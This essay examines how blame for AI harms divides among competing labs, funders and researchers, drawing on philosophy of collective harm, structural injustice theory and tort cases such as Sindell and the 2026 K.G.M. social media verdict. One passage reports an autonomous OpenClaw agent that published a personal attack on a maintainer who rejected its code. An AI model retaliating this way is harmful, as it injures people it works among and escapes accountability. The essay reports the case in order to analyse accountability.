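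A lab may argue that if it had not done the work, somebody else would have. This assumes that somebody else is able and willing to do it, which is plausible for a cheap product that hundreds of companies could copy, but less so for a model that only a handful can afford to train. A lab that makes this argument should be able to name the likely replacement.

The rival's output must also replace the lab's own instead of adding to it. If A closed and B and C carried on as before, the total would fall to 3, so their existence alone does not help A. A has to show that B or C would expand, or that a newcomer, D, would take over A's customers.

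The replacement must also be harmful enough. B and C add 3 units, so the fact-checkers would fall behind only if D added at least 2. Suppose A is certain that D would appear, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that D would add that much. Even though "someone else will build it" is true, A would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 70% by stopping. If D would be more careless than A, stopping could make things worse, as Anthropic argued about pausing while less careful developers went ahead. But every lab has an interest in believing that it is the careful one, so the claim needs evidence about both labs' precautions.

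The timing of any replacement also matters. If D needed six months to replace A and the election took place in the fourth month, A's withdrawal would protect that election even if D eventually produced as many videos.

The argument also assumes that the lab's choice doesn't affect its rivals. But D may be entering the market only because A has shown that it is profitable, and B may be hurrying only because A is. If the labs are in a stag hunt, each may be building only because it expects the others to.

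Friedenberg and Halpern examine this problem using the example of a hundred fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each is almost certain that at least ten others will, so they all overfish, and the fish die out. Since each expected the fish to die out whatever he did, a formula that considers one person at a time gives each of them almost no blame, even though the hundred together are plainly to blame.

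Their solution is based on what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost. They take the resulting fall in the probability of harm and reduce it according to the extra cost, measured against a figure that the analyst chooses. If three identical labs could have cut the probability from 90% to 20%, at a cost that reduces the result by a quarter, the group's blame is 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. The Shapley value gives each lab a third of this, about 0.18. The figure falls towards zero as coordination becomes harder, so a lab's claim that antitrust law prevented it from agreeing on precautions is relevant. Its willingness to coordinate doesn't affect the result, because the formula accounts only for whether coordination was feasible and what it would have cost.

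The last premise is moral. Even if stopping would change nothing, carrying on could still be wrong. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, someone with fewer scruples will take it. Many people think he still has a strong reason to refuse. Nefsky calls a case "closed" if the outcome is already settled and "open" if it depends on what people do next. She argues that these raise different problems, and that people have additional or stronger reasons to act in open cases. A lab that says "someone else will" describes its case as closed. It may be right about its own choice, but the case remains open for the labs as a group while they could all still stop.

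*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends the opposite view of closed cases. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, refusing to join them is pointless and the fault is theirs. On this view, a case is a real problem for a moral theory only if the people who together cause the harm are all following the theory correctly. That could describe AI labs if each correctly predicts what the others will do and none considers what they could do jointly.

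### When no single act seems to matter

In the replacement argument, one lab's output makes no difference because another's would take its place. Some harms raise a different puzzle, because each contribution seems too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns up the current in a victim's body by one notch. Nobody could feel a single notch, but a thousand notches cause agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him.

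Parfit first answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not settle which acts belong to the set. A torturer can reply that his notch made no difference, so his act was not among those that did the harm. Parfit had abandoned his answer by then, writing in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

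Kagan tries to show that each act has bad expected effects of its own. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. Since that order means suffering for 25 chickens, the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. The same reasoning works for any threshold, because a higher threshold lowers the chance of triggering an order but raises the number of chickens ordered by the same factor.

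Lab C could reason in this way about its fake videos. Suppose it doesn't know how many units its rivals will add and thinks every whole number from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Its own unit is decisive only if the others add exactly 4, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If the harm would mislead a million voters, C's unit misleads 100,000 on average. The others actually add 6, so C makes no difference, but it could not have known that when it acted.

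Kagan accepts that his argument fails for anyone who knows their act will make no difference. A customer who learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today can buy the 67th without affecting the order. Similarly, if A and B published their figures, C would learn that its videos added no harm, and this argument would no longer count against them. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, challenges the argument more broadly. Stock and waste in a supply chain can absorb small changes in demand, so a shopper who knows about them may have good reason to think the chance of affecting production is much smaller than the average suggests. This objection has less force for AI labs that do not know the amount of misuse that moderators and other defences can absorb.

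The torturers case is harder for Kagan, since no single notch seems to trigger anything. He argues that this cannot be true of every notch. The victim says he is not in pain when the current is off, and says he is when all thousand notches are on. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, his answer could never change. At least one notch must therefore make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

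Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and she maintains this in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016). Pain may be vague, as baldness is. A man who loses his hairs one at a time ends up bald, although losing no single hair made him so. The victim's answer about how much it hurts has to change at some notch, but this does not prove that the notch made the pain worse. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan, arguing that either many of the acts do a little harm or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

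Nefsky's solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as many voters believe their votes do. But she does not think every contribution helps. In one of her examples, a vending machine sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar note, another a ten-dollar note and a third a quarter. The quarter cannot buy anyone an extra bar, whatever the other two do. If all three put their money in, the quarter would still be 1.6% of the total, so assigning shares in proportion to contributions can give credit or blame for a contribution that could never have mattered.

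This puzzle is more relevant to gradual harms, such as a loss of public trust in the news, where a single fake video may make no detectable difference. Many of the harms that critics attribute to AI do not raise it. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim, and a biased decision denies a particular person a job or a loan.

### Funders and researchers

Funders and researchers usually affect the public through what labs do. A measure based on units of hazard gives them no share because they make no videos. The other measures can include them if the causal model specifies how the labs' output depends on what funders and researchers do.

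Suppose lab A could not operate without a particular funder. The harm then depends on the funder as much as on A, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, while B and C stay at 1/2. With four actors, the Shapley values become 5/12 each for A and the funder and 1/12 each for B and C. B's and C's shares have halved, although neither lab did anything differently, because A's side now counts as two actors. One way to avoid this is to divide the harm among the three labs first and then split A's 2/3 equally with the funder, so that A and the funder get 1/3 each. The math doesn't determine which method is right, so a critic who adds funders should explain why they count as separate actors.

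Few funders are indispensable. If A could have found enough money elsewhere to add 2 units instead of 4, the total without the grant would have been 5, which is still enough to cause the harm. The grant is a but-for cause only if A would otherwise have added no more than 1 unit. It can still be a cause on the Halpern-Pearl account, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because it would have been decisive if C had dropped out. A critic therefore needs evidence of how much A would have added without the grant, which the size of the grant alone does not provide.

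Researchers can matter more than any one lab. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that all three labs use, and each lab would have produced half as many videos without it. The total would then have been 3.5, so the publication passes the but-for test, which labs B and C fail. If another team was about to publish the same method, the researcher can make the replacement argument, which needs the same premises as before.

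Later decisions by other people complicate these cases. In an example that Halpern takes from Hart and Honoré, Anne carelessly spills petrol. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in the petrol, but not if he throws one in to start a fire. Halpern can reproduce such judgements by ranking situations by how normal they are and allowing comparisons only with those at least as normal as the real one. He admits that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom. A funder's lawyer could rank a lab's misuse of a grant as highly abnormal, while a critic could call it routine. Evidence of how labs had used earlier grants would help to decide between these rankings.

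### What every measure takes for granted

All these calculations assume we already know the causal structure, including how much each lab adds, how the contributions combine and where the threshold lies. Chockler and Halpern state this assumption. The table shows how the shares change when only the threshold changes and each lab adds either its full amount or nothing.

| Harm begins at | Degrees of responsibility (A, B, C) | Shapley values (A, B, C) |
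|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 units | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 6 units | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 7 units | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

As the threshold at which harm begins changes, C's Shapley value goes from zero to one sixth, back to zero, and then to one third. The proportional shares don't change, but only because their calculation leaves out the threshold.

One response is to average over the possible thresholds. If we know only that 7 units caused harm, and consider every threshold from 1 to 7 equally likely, the average Shapley values are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. These equal the proportional shares, because each unit has the same chance of being the one that crosses the threshold. Dividing harm by output is therefore a reasonable default when nobody knows where the threshold is. It becomes harder to defend as evidence about the threshold improves.

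Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define degree of blame, which is an actor's expected degree of responsibility, given what it believes or ought to believe. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging still requires a list of possible causal structures and a probability for each, and critics and companies are likely to disagree about both.

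Whether one actor counts as a cause can also depend on what another actor could have done. Halpern discusses Wright's case of two factories that release 15 and 13 units of waste into a river, where 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory can only switch its discharge on or off, the second is not a cause, because its 13 units never make a difference. If the first could have released 4 units instead, the second is a cause, because its waste would then have been decisive. Similarly, whether an AI lab counts as a cause of harm might depend on whether a rival lab could have limited access to its own model or could only have released or withheld it.

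People who agree on all the facts can still choose different causal models. Halpern imagines a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer may blame the sharp bend, and a politician the law that allows 18-year-olds to drink. Halpern considers this flexibility an advantage, because each explanation suggests something that could prevent the next crash. In his framework, only things that can vary in the model can be causes. A company therefore rules out competition as a cause if it treats competition as a fixed background condition, and a critic rules out the company's decisions by treating those as fixed. Both should have to show that whatever they treat as fixed was beyond anyone's control.

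## Who is morally responsible when no one planned the harm

Even knowing a lab's exact causal share of a harm would not show how much blame it deserves. A lab may contribute to a harm it could not have foreseen, or recklessly release a model that turns out to make no difference to the outcome. Critics of the industry also often confuse two meanings of "responsible". It can mean deserving blame for a past harm, which depends on what someone knew, why they acted and what else they could have done. It can also mean having a duty to change the conditions that produced the harm, and this duty can fall on people who did nothing wrong. The new head of a regulator is not to blame for dangerous models that her predecessor ignored, but she has a duty to deal with them.

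### Which groups can deserve blame

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can deserve blame in its own right if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge them, and has enough control to choose. A company can meet all three conditions, because its board and procedures allow it to form judgements and act on them.

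A company's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should release a model only if its tests were adequate and its safeguards work. The first director believes both, the second trusts only the tests, and the third trusts only the safeguards. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one and the company releases the model, although two of the three directors think it should not. If the model then hurts someone, those two can truthfully say they thought the release was wrong. Blaming only the individual directors may leave some of the blame unassigned, and List and Pettit would assign it to the company.

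An industry does not meet these conditions. OpenAI, Google and Meta have no procedure for forming a joint judgement about how fast to release models. The Frontier Model Forum has a procedure for sharing information about threats, but none covering its members' wider conduct. A critic who blames "the industry" must therefore mean either that its members are to blame or that they should have organised themselves and didn't.

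The philosopher Virginia Held defended a claim of the second kind in 1970. In one of her examples, three strangers are walking down a street when a building collapses and traps a fourth person, who is bleeding. They could free the victim together, but they never agree on how to do it, and the victim dies. They were not a group agent, so they could not deserve blame as one for choosing badly, but Held thought they could still be to blame as a collection for failing to become a group that could decide. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* makes a similar case about global warming, which it treats as something people cause together and none can stop alone.

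Held's strangers had no competing interests and could have organised in a few seconds, whereas AI companies would have to trust their rivals, and antitrust law prohibits some of the agreements they might make. But the companies have had years instead of minutes, and their leaders know one another. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, so they could have jointly asked for binding limits without agreeing on any among themselves. Held's argument supports blaming them for not using that option sooner, though a company that tried to organise the others deserves less of the blame than one that ignored the option.

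### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young developed her account of responsibility by considering how clothes are made and sold. A shopper buys a shirt that someone sewed during a twelve-hour shift in a hot, locked room. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) accepted that factory managers who break labour law deserve punishment, and she called this way of assigning responsibility the liability model. But punishing one manager does not change the pressures on the next, and the shopper, the retailer and the brand all help maintain those pressures by following ordinary rules.

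Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process through their actions shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply blame. People can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott would not improve conditions in a factory. Applying the liability model means looking for departures from normal behaviour, but Young wanted people to question what they consider normal. In AI, one such norm might be releasing a model because a rival is about to release one.

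In her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young offered four grounds for deciding what each participant should do. Power is influence over the process, which a leading developer has and most of its customers lack. Privilege is benefit from the process, and those who have it can often adapt to change more easily. A well-paid engineer, for example, can afford to turn down a project. Interest is what someone stands to gain from reform, so victims have it too, and they often know most about the problem. Collective ability belongs to people who are already organised, such as the members of a union, a professional body or the Frontier Model Forum.

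Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, objects that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this responsibility. He imagines people who have no connection with child prostitution but could greatly reduce it by acting together. They seem to have a responsibility to do so, although they have none under Young's model. He also thinks some participants have a good excuse, or other duties that matter more. He suggests participation matters mostly because participants tend to benefit from the injustice, cause it, have ties to its victims or be able to change it. The same problems arise with AI. More than a billion people use the technology, so participation hardly narrows down who is responsible, and an independent academic who can find dangerous flaws may have a strong duty to help despite taking no part in the race.

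### Does the model let powerful firms escape blame?

If nobody is to blame for a structural injustice, a powerful company can call its conduct structural and accept only a vague duty to help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a version of this worry in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that if someone ought to work against an injustice and doesn't, they are eventually guilty of that failure.

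Browne (2024), in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, defends Young with the story of Rosa, who rents a house near her job in London and so adds slightly to the demand that prices other people out of housing. Rosa is connected in the same way to thousands of other injustices, and if she were guilty of each one she failed to fight, nobody could escape guilt. This argument defends Rosa well but an AI developer poorly, because a developer faces a small number of serious risks, employs people to study them and can influence them much more than Rosa can influence London rents. Browne confines structural injustice to harms that nobody can trace to particular wrongdoers, so her argument does not excuse a company whose own decision led to an identifiable harm.

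In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown answers the worry by revising Young's concept. She divides structural injustices according to what powerful agents can foresee, change and intend.

| Kind | Conditions | McKeown's example | Who is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or could foresee the injustice, and no agent can remedy it | Possibly climate change, if ending it requires a new economic system | Nobody is to blame, but everyone involved should work for change |
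| Avoidable | The injustice is foreseeable, and agents who could remedy it fail to do so | Lack of decent housing | Powerful agents who fail to act |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents benefit from the injustice and keep it going on purpose | Sweatshop labour | Powerful agents who keep it going |

Young treated housing deprivation as something that nobody in particular could prevent. McKeown points out that governments and landlords could do a great deal about it. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx, for example, prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. McKeown doubts that any purely structural injustice exists.

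Under McKeown's definitions, an injustice that is foreseeable but that no single agent can remedy is neither pure nor avoidable. A race between AI developers would fit this description if each could see the danger but none could stop the race alone. It becomes avoidable once a government can stop it, or if several companies that could stop it together count as an agent. Held's argument is a reason to count them as one. The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi also objects that McKeown never defines what makes an outcome an injustice and that she says too little about intention. The second objection matters for AI because a company may want the revenue from a harmful practice without wanting the harm.

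### Complicity in what others do

An engineer at a large lab may say that the lab would have released the same model without her. Young would say she shares the duty to change the lab's conduct, but would not blame her. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gave a reason to hold her accountable. He argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, even if their part makes no difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that each had almost no effect on how much of the city burned.

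The engineer has a weaker defence under Kutz's principle than under a causal test, because she knows what the lab is building and intends to help build it. The principle does not make her as blameworthy as the executive who chose the release date. It also does not make her complicit in every misuse by customers, such as fraud, because she is not trying to help them commit it.

Kutz's principle works much less well between companies than within one. OpenAI's engineers intend to do their part in OpenAI's work, not in Google's, and the two companies don't share a project merely because competition makes each work faster. Kutz found it harder to explain accountability for harms such as air pollution, where drivers have no shared plan. If companies agree on a joint policy, each becomes complicit in what any of them does under it.

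### Are the injustices of AI benchmarks avoidable?

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies both Young's and McKeown's ideas to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. High scores bring prestige, citations and customers, so researchers work on whatever the popular tests measure. Branford and Kraft argue that this produces four of the five kinds of oppression Young described in 1990. Large companies profit from other researchers' work on raising scores (exploitation). Researchers who lack computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition (marginalisation). Many skilled people compete on terms they had no part in setting (powerlessness). The outlook of a few Western institutions passes for a neutral standard (cultural imperialism).

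They concede that benchmarking has "the hallmarks of *pure* structural injustice", because no single actor created the race and most people in it mean well. But they still call the injustice avoidable, arguing that the harms are now foreseeable and that influential companies could change the system but prefer to benefit from it.

There is strong evidence that the problems are foreseeable. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which relied on a disputed definition of what they were testing or gave none. In another study of 20 question-answering tests, several had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. Critics had been publishing similar warnings for years.

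The evidence about what companies could change is more mixed. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and the company that built it agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI had announced o3's score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the test was only verbal. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each company could easily have behaved better. But these are particular acts by known companies, so they are ordinary wrongs under the liability model and show little about whether anyone could change the wider system.

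Branford and Kraft support that claim mainly with studies showing that well-funded laboratories create more and more of the popular benchmarks. These studies are evidence of influence, but they do not show that any one company could end the field's dependence on scores. If a company stopped publishing its results, customers could still compare its rivals'. Branford and Kraft also acknowledge that nobody yet has a better alternative.

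Branford and Kraft's best evidence that developers have the capacity to change is in a footnote about OpenAI, which published an analysis showing that leading models had already seen material from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and explained why it no longer used the test. A leading company can therefore abandon a benchmark when it chooses to. If other developers followed and moved to a sounder test, the label "avoidable" would fit the reliance on flawed benchmarks well. If they kept advertising their old scores, change would depend more on regulators or on companies acting together. The label is already justified for secret funding and selective reporting, but Branford and Kraft have not yet shown that it applies to the dominance of benchmarks as a whole.

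It is also uncertain how much of this is unjust. A university group that cannot afford to compete for the top score has lost an opportunity, but so have most people who want to do expensive research. The case for injustice is stronger for people whose language popular tests don't cover, because developers have less reason to make models work well for them.

### When competitive pressure is an excuse

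A company that blames competition may be arguing that its act was right in the circumstances, which is a justification, or admitting that the act was wrong but giving a reason to blame it less, which is an excuse. Anthropic offered a justification when it argued that pausing alone would put the least careful developers in the lead, and it needs evidence about what those developers would do. A company that says only that it would have lost customers is offering an excuse, and it needs evidence about its own losses.

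Pressure is a stronger excuse when giving in was the only way to avoid a serious loss. Young described garment factory owners who operate close to insolvency while rivals constantly try to undercut them and foreign brands dictate terms. If such an owner cannot afford better ventilation, much of the responsibility lies with people who have more power over prices. A leading AI developer may also face heavy losses, but it can usually raise more money, delay one product or sell a weaker one, and it may lose its lead without going out of business.

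Competitive pressure is a weaker excuse when the harm is large. We readily forgive a shopkeeper who opens on a public holiday because the shop next door does, but we should be much slower to forgive a company that exposes millions of strangers to a danger they never accepted, even if it would lose more by holding back than the shopkeeper would by closing. The excuse is also weaker if the company helped create the pressure, for example by announcing an early release that made its rivals hurry. It weakens further the longer the company has known about the pressure. An executive who has just learned that a rival is about to release a model has few options, but one who has warned about the race for three years has had time to prepare some.

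Competitive pressure can excuse a company only for what the pressure made hard to avoid, which rarely includes concealment. A company that takes a risk because of its rivals should therefore still tell the public how large the risk is. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to do this, and the company can use them to say that the industry's overall risk is too high even when it goes ahead. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, and that outside reviewers examine the reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replied to this kind of complaint that no well-established organisations exist to do the reviewing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

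The company should also try to remove the competitive pressure. Young noted that when a state enforces minimum labour standards, decent employers need not fear that less scrupulous ones will undersell them. A company that says it would be more careful if its rivals had to be should want a similar rule for AI. If it lobbies against every such rule, it undermines its excuse, because it is helping to maintain the pressure it complains about. It may reasonably oppose a badly drafted bill, but then it should publish the version it would accept. Until a rule exists, it still owes the public every precaution that would barely set it back against its rivals.

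### Developers, funders and researchers

Developers are the clearest candidates for blame. Each is a group agent, knows a great deal about its own models and decides when to release them. How much blame a developer deserves for a particular harm depends on what its staff had found, what safeguards it could have added and how strong its excuse is. Developers also have the most power to change the race between them, so they have a duty to press for common rules even if no one has proved them at fault.

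Funders vary more. An investor who threatens to withdraw unless a lab shortens its tests shares the blame for the result, and any excuse the threat gives the lab is partly a reason to blame the investor. Someone whose pension fund owns a few technology shares has almost no say and, like Rosa, carries at most a small share of the duty to push for change. Google's stake in Anthropic generally carries no votes, but Google benefits from it and also sells Anthropic computing power, so it has more privilege and power than its voting rights suggest. A foundation may tilt a field towards its favourite topics without expecting to, but it can deserve blame if it carries on once it has good evidence of the effect. It could, for example, publish its grants in full or fund some researchers who doubt its priorities.

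A doctoral student who chases benchmark scores to get a job has little power and a good excuse. A senior scientist who designs a popular test or sits on the committee of a major conference has a much weaker excuse, because committees can require authors to disclose their funding and explain what their tests measure. Employees of AI companies are harder to replace together than one at a time. The 1,200 who signed the July 2026 petition showed some of the collective ability Young had in mind, and their high pay makes it easier for many of them to take risks. On Kutz's view, those who help build a system they believe is dangerous are also complicit in its release, unless they can show that staying enabled them to make it safer.

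### Where experts would place responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts answered a similar question by rating how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They did this over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as regulators, primarily responsible, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts rated them and AI users as the most vulnerable.

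The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A regulator could therefore score 5 because it can prevent a harm, and a developer could score 5 because it would cause one. This definition suits a study of who should act, but the scores do not measure whom the experts would blame after a harm. The seven kinds of actor did not include investors or researchers, so the study gives no guidance about them as groups.

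One expert thought giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". But Young gave victims a share of responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change. The two views are compatible if victims' responsibility means joining with others to demand reform, and does not reduce what developers owe them.

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that companies and public debate already place too much of the burden on individual users. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information, but its confident tone discourages checking. Character.ai reminds people that its companions are not real, and academic researchers have calculated how much energy it takes to thank a chatbot. Maitra and colleagues accept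 that some users are at fault, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court.

They also claim that moral criticism of individuals crowds out political action, citing research on the climate debate. This needs to be tested separately for AI, as does the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Their argument about design does not depend on it. Warning users about a danger does not release a company from fixing it if the company could have removed it at a reasonable cost.

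### When nobody can be made to answer

Someone may deserve blame even though nobody can call them to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a court, a regulator or the public, and may face consequences. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, it lists 20 conditions, in nine categories, that can prevent accountability. Some concern organisations, such as a supply chain with so many companies that each can blame another. Others concern the technology, such as decisions that nobody can trace to their source, or people's attitudes, such as users blaming the chatbot itself.

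Nguyen and colleagues tested the list of 20 conditions on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents that act with little supervision. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name and its own blog, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

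The total is weak evidence about AI in general, because the system chosen for study was unusually autonomous and the analysis relied on three public sources. The case also provides little evidence about competition between companies, since pressure to put profit before accountability was one of the three conditions not found. It does show that a victim can have nobody to confront even when there is an obvious candidate for blame, the person who deployed the agent.

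Nguyen and colleagues say accountability is impossible "regardless of effort" under their conditions, by which they mean as long as the arrangement of people, systems and rules stays the same. They accept that most of the conditions could change. A company can name one person to answer for each system, and lawmakers can set penalties larger than the profit from breaking a rule. But no rule can change an AI agent's inability to feel punishment or remorse, so they suggest keeping agents out of some settings, or deciding in advance which human must pay for the damage, whether or not that person was at fault.

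## How courts divide harm among firms that did not conspire

A person injured by several companies can sue them even if they never agreed to act together. Most such claims fall under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. A company cannot defend itself by showing that others acted the same way, because the court judges each company's conduct separately. Causation is harder to prove when a harm has several causes, and courts have developed special rules for such cases.

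### Four rules for shared causes

American courts often ask whether a company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it helped to bring the harm about. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds the but-for test, and judges leave it out when each of two causes alone would have been enough to produce the harm. The Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) adds that a company can't escape liability just because someone else's conduct was also a substantial factor.

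When several companies are liable, the liability rule determines who pays. Suppose a court awards $1 million and holds company A 70% responsible and company B 30%. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from A, which must then try to recover $300,000 from B. Under several liability, A owes only $700,000. If B is bankrupt, the missing $300,000 is A's loss under the first rule and the claimant's under the second. Since 1986, liability in California has generally been joint and several for financial losses such as medical bills, but only several for non-economic losses such as pain and distress.

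Alternative liability applies when several people were careless but only one of them caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), decided by the California Supreme Court, two hunters fired at a quail and towards their companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so there was a 50% chance that it was either hunter's, and the victim could not show that either one had probably hit him. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and held both liable for the whole damage because neither could. The rule applies only if every defendant was negligent and, as the same court later emphasised, the victim has sued everyone who could have caused the injury.

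Market-share liability relaxes the last condition. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It can cause cancer in daughters exposed to it before birth. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time Sindell fell ill, nobody could identify the maker of her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it showed that it had not made those pills. The court stressed that all the companies had used an identical formula and that Sindell was not to blame for the missing evidence. In 1985 the same court held that suing a single maker with 10% of national sales did not meet the substantial-share requirement.

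Under the rule in *Sindell*, a company might have to pay for an injury it most likely did not cause, as the dissenting judges objected, but its total payments across all cases would roughly match the harm it did. Suppose 100 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company made 20% of the pills. If every woman sues, the company pays each of them $200,000, or $20 million altogether, which is roughly the harm its pills did. Under the ordinary rule it would pay nothing, because no woman could show that its pills had probably injured her.

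### The Los Angeles social media verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial-factor test to two companies that compete for young people's attention. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. had sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, claiming that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants.

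K.G.M. accused each company of designing its platform negligently and failing to warn of the danger. Neither claim required any agreement between the companies. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen.

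All four companies had asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to end the case without a trial. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. already had mental health problems before she used its app, and Snap pointed to the many other documented causes. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl left both arguments to the jury because a platform could have made existing problems worse. She also treated an expert's evidence about features shared by several platforms as relevant to TikTok. This similarity helped K.G.M. because she could use some of the same research against more than one company.

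At the trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers produced a Meta document about bringing children in "as tweens" to win over teenagers. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that an internal memo showed 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. K.G.M. testified that she would hurry to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. The companies replied that her medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube also argued that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on its short videos, the part of the site with infinite scroll, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

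After nine days of deliberation, the jurors found both companies negligent. They answered the same seven questions about each. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta records their finding that the company's negligent design or operation of Instagram and its failure to warn were both substantial factors in the plaintiff's harm. They reached the same findings about YouTube. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Because they also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, they added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. Meta therefore owed $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million. The verdict required only nine votes, and the jury split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on the damages and their division, according to the Daily Journal.

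Both companies asked for a new trial or for a judgment overturning the verdict. Kuhl refused on 9 June, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026).

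The appeals are likely to center on the separation of design from content. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) criticizes the verdict, arguing that platforms deliver speech and that novels and television series are also designed to hold people's attention. An endless feed with nothing worth watching would hold hardly anyone, so the harm probably required both the feed's design and its content. The design can still be a cause of the harm when the content is also necessary, but this makes it hard to say how much of the harm would have remained if the same videos had appeared on a page that ended.

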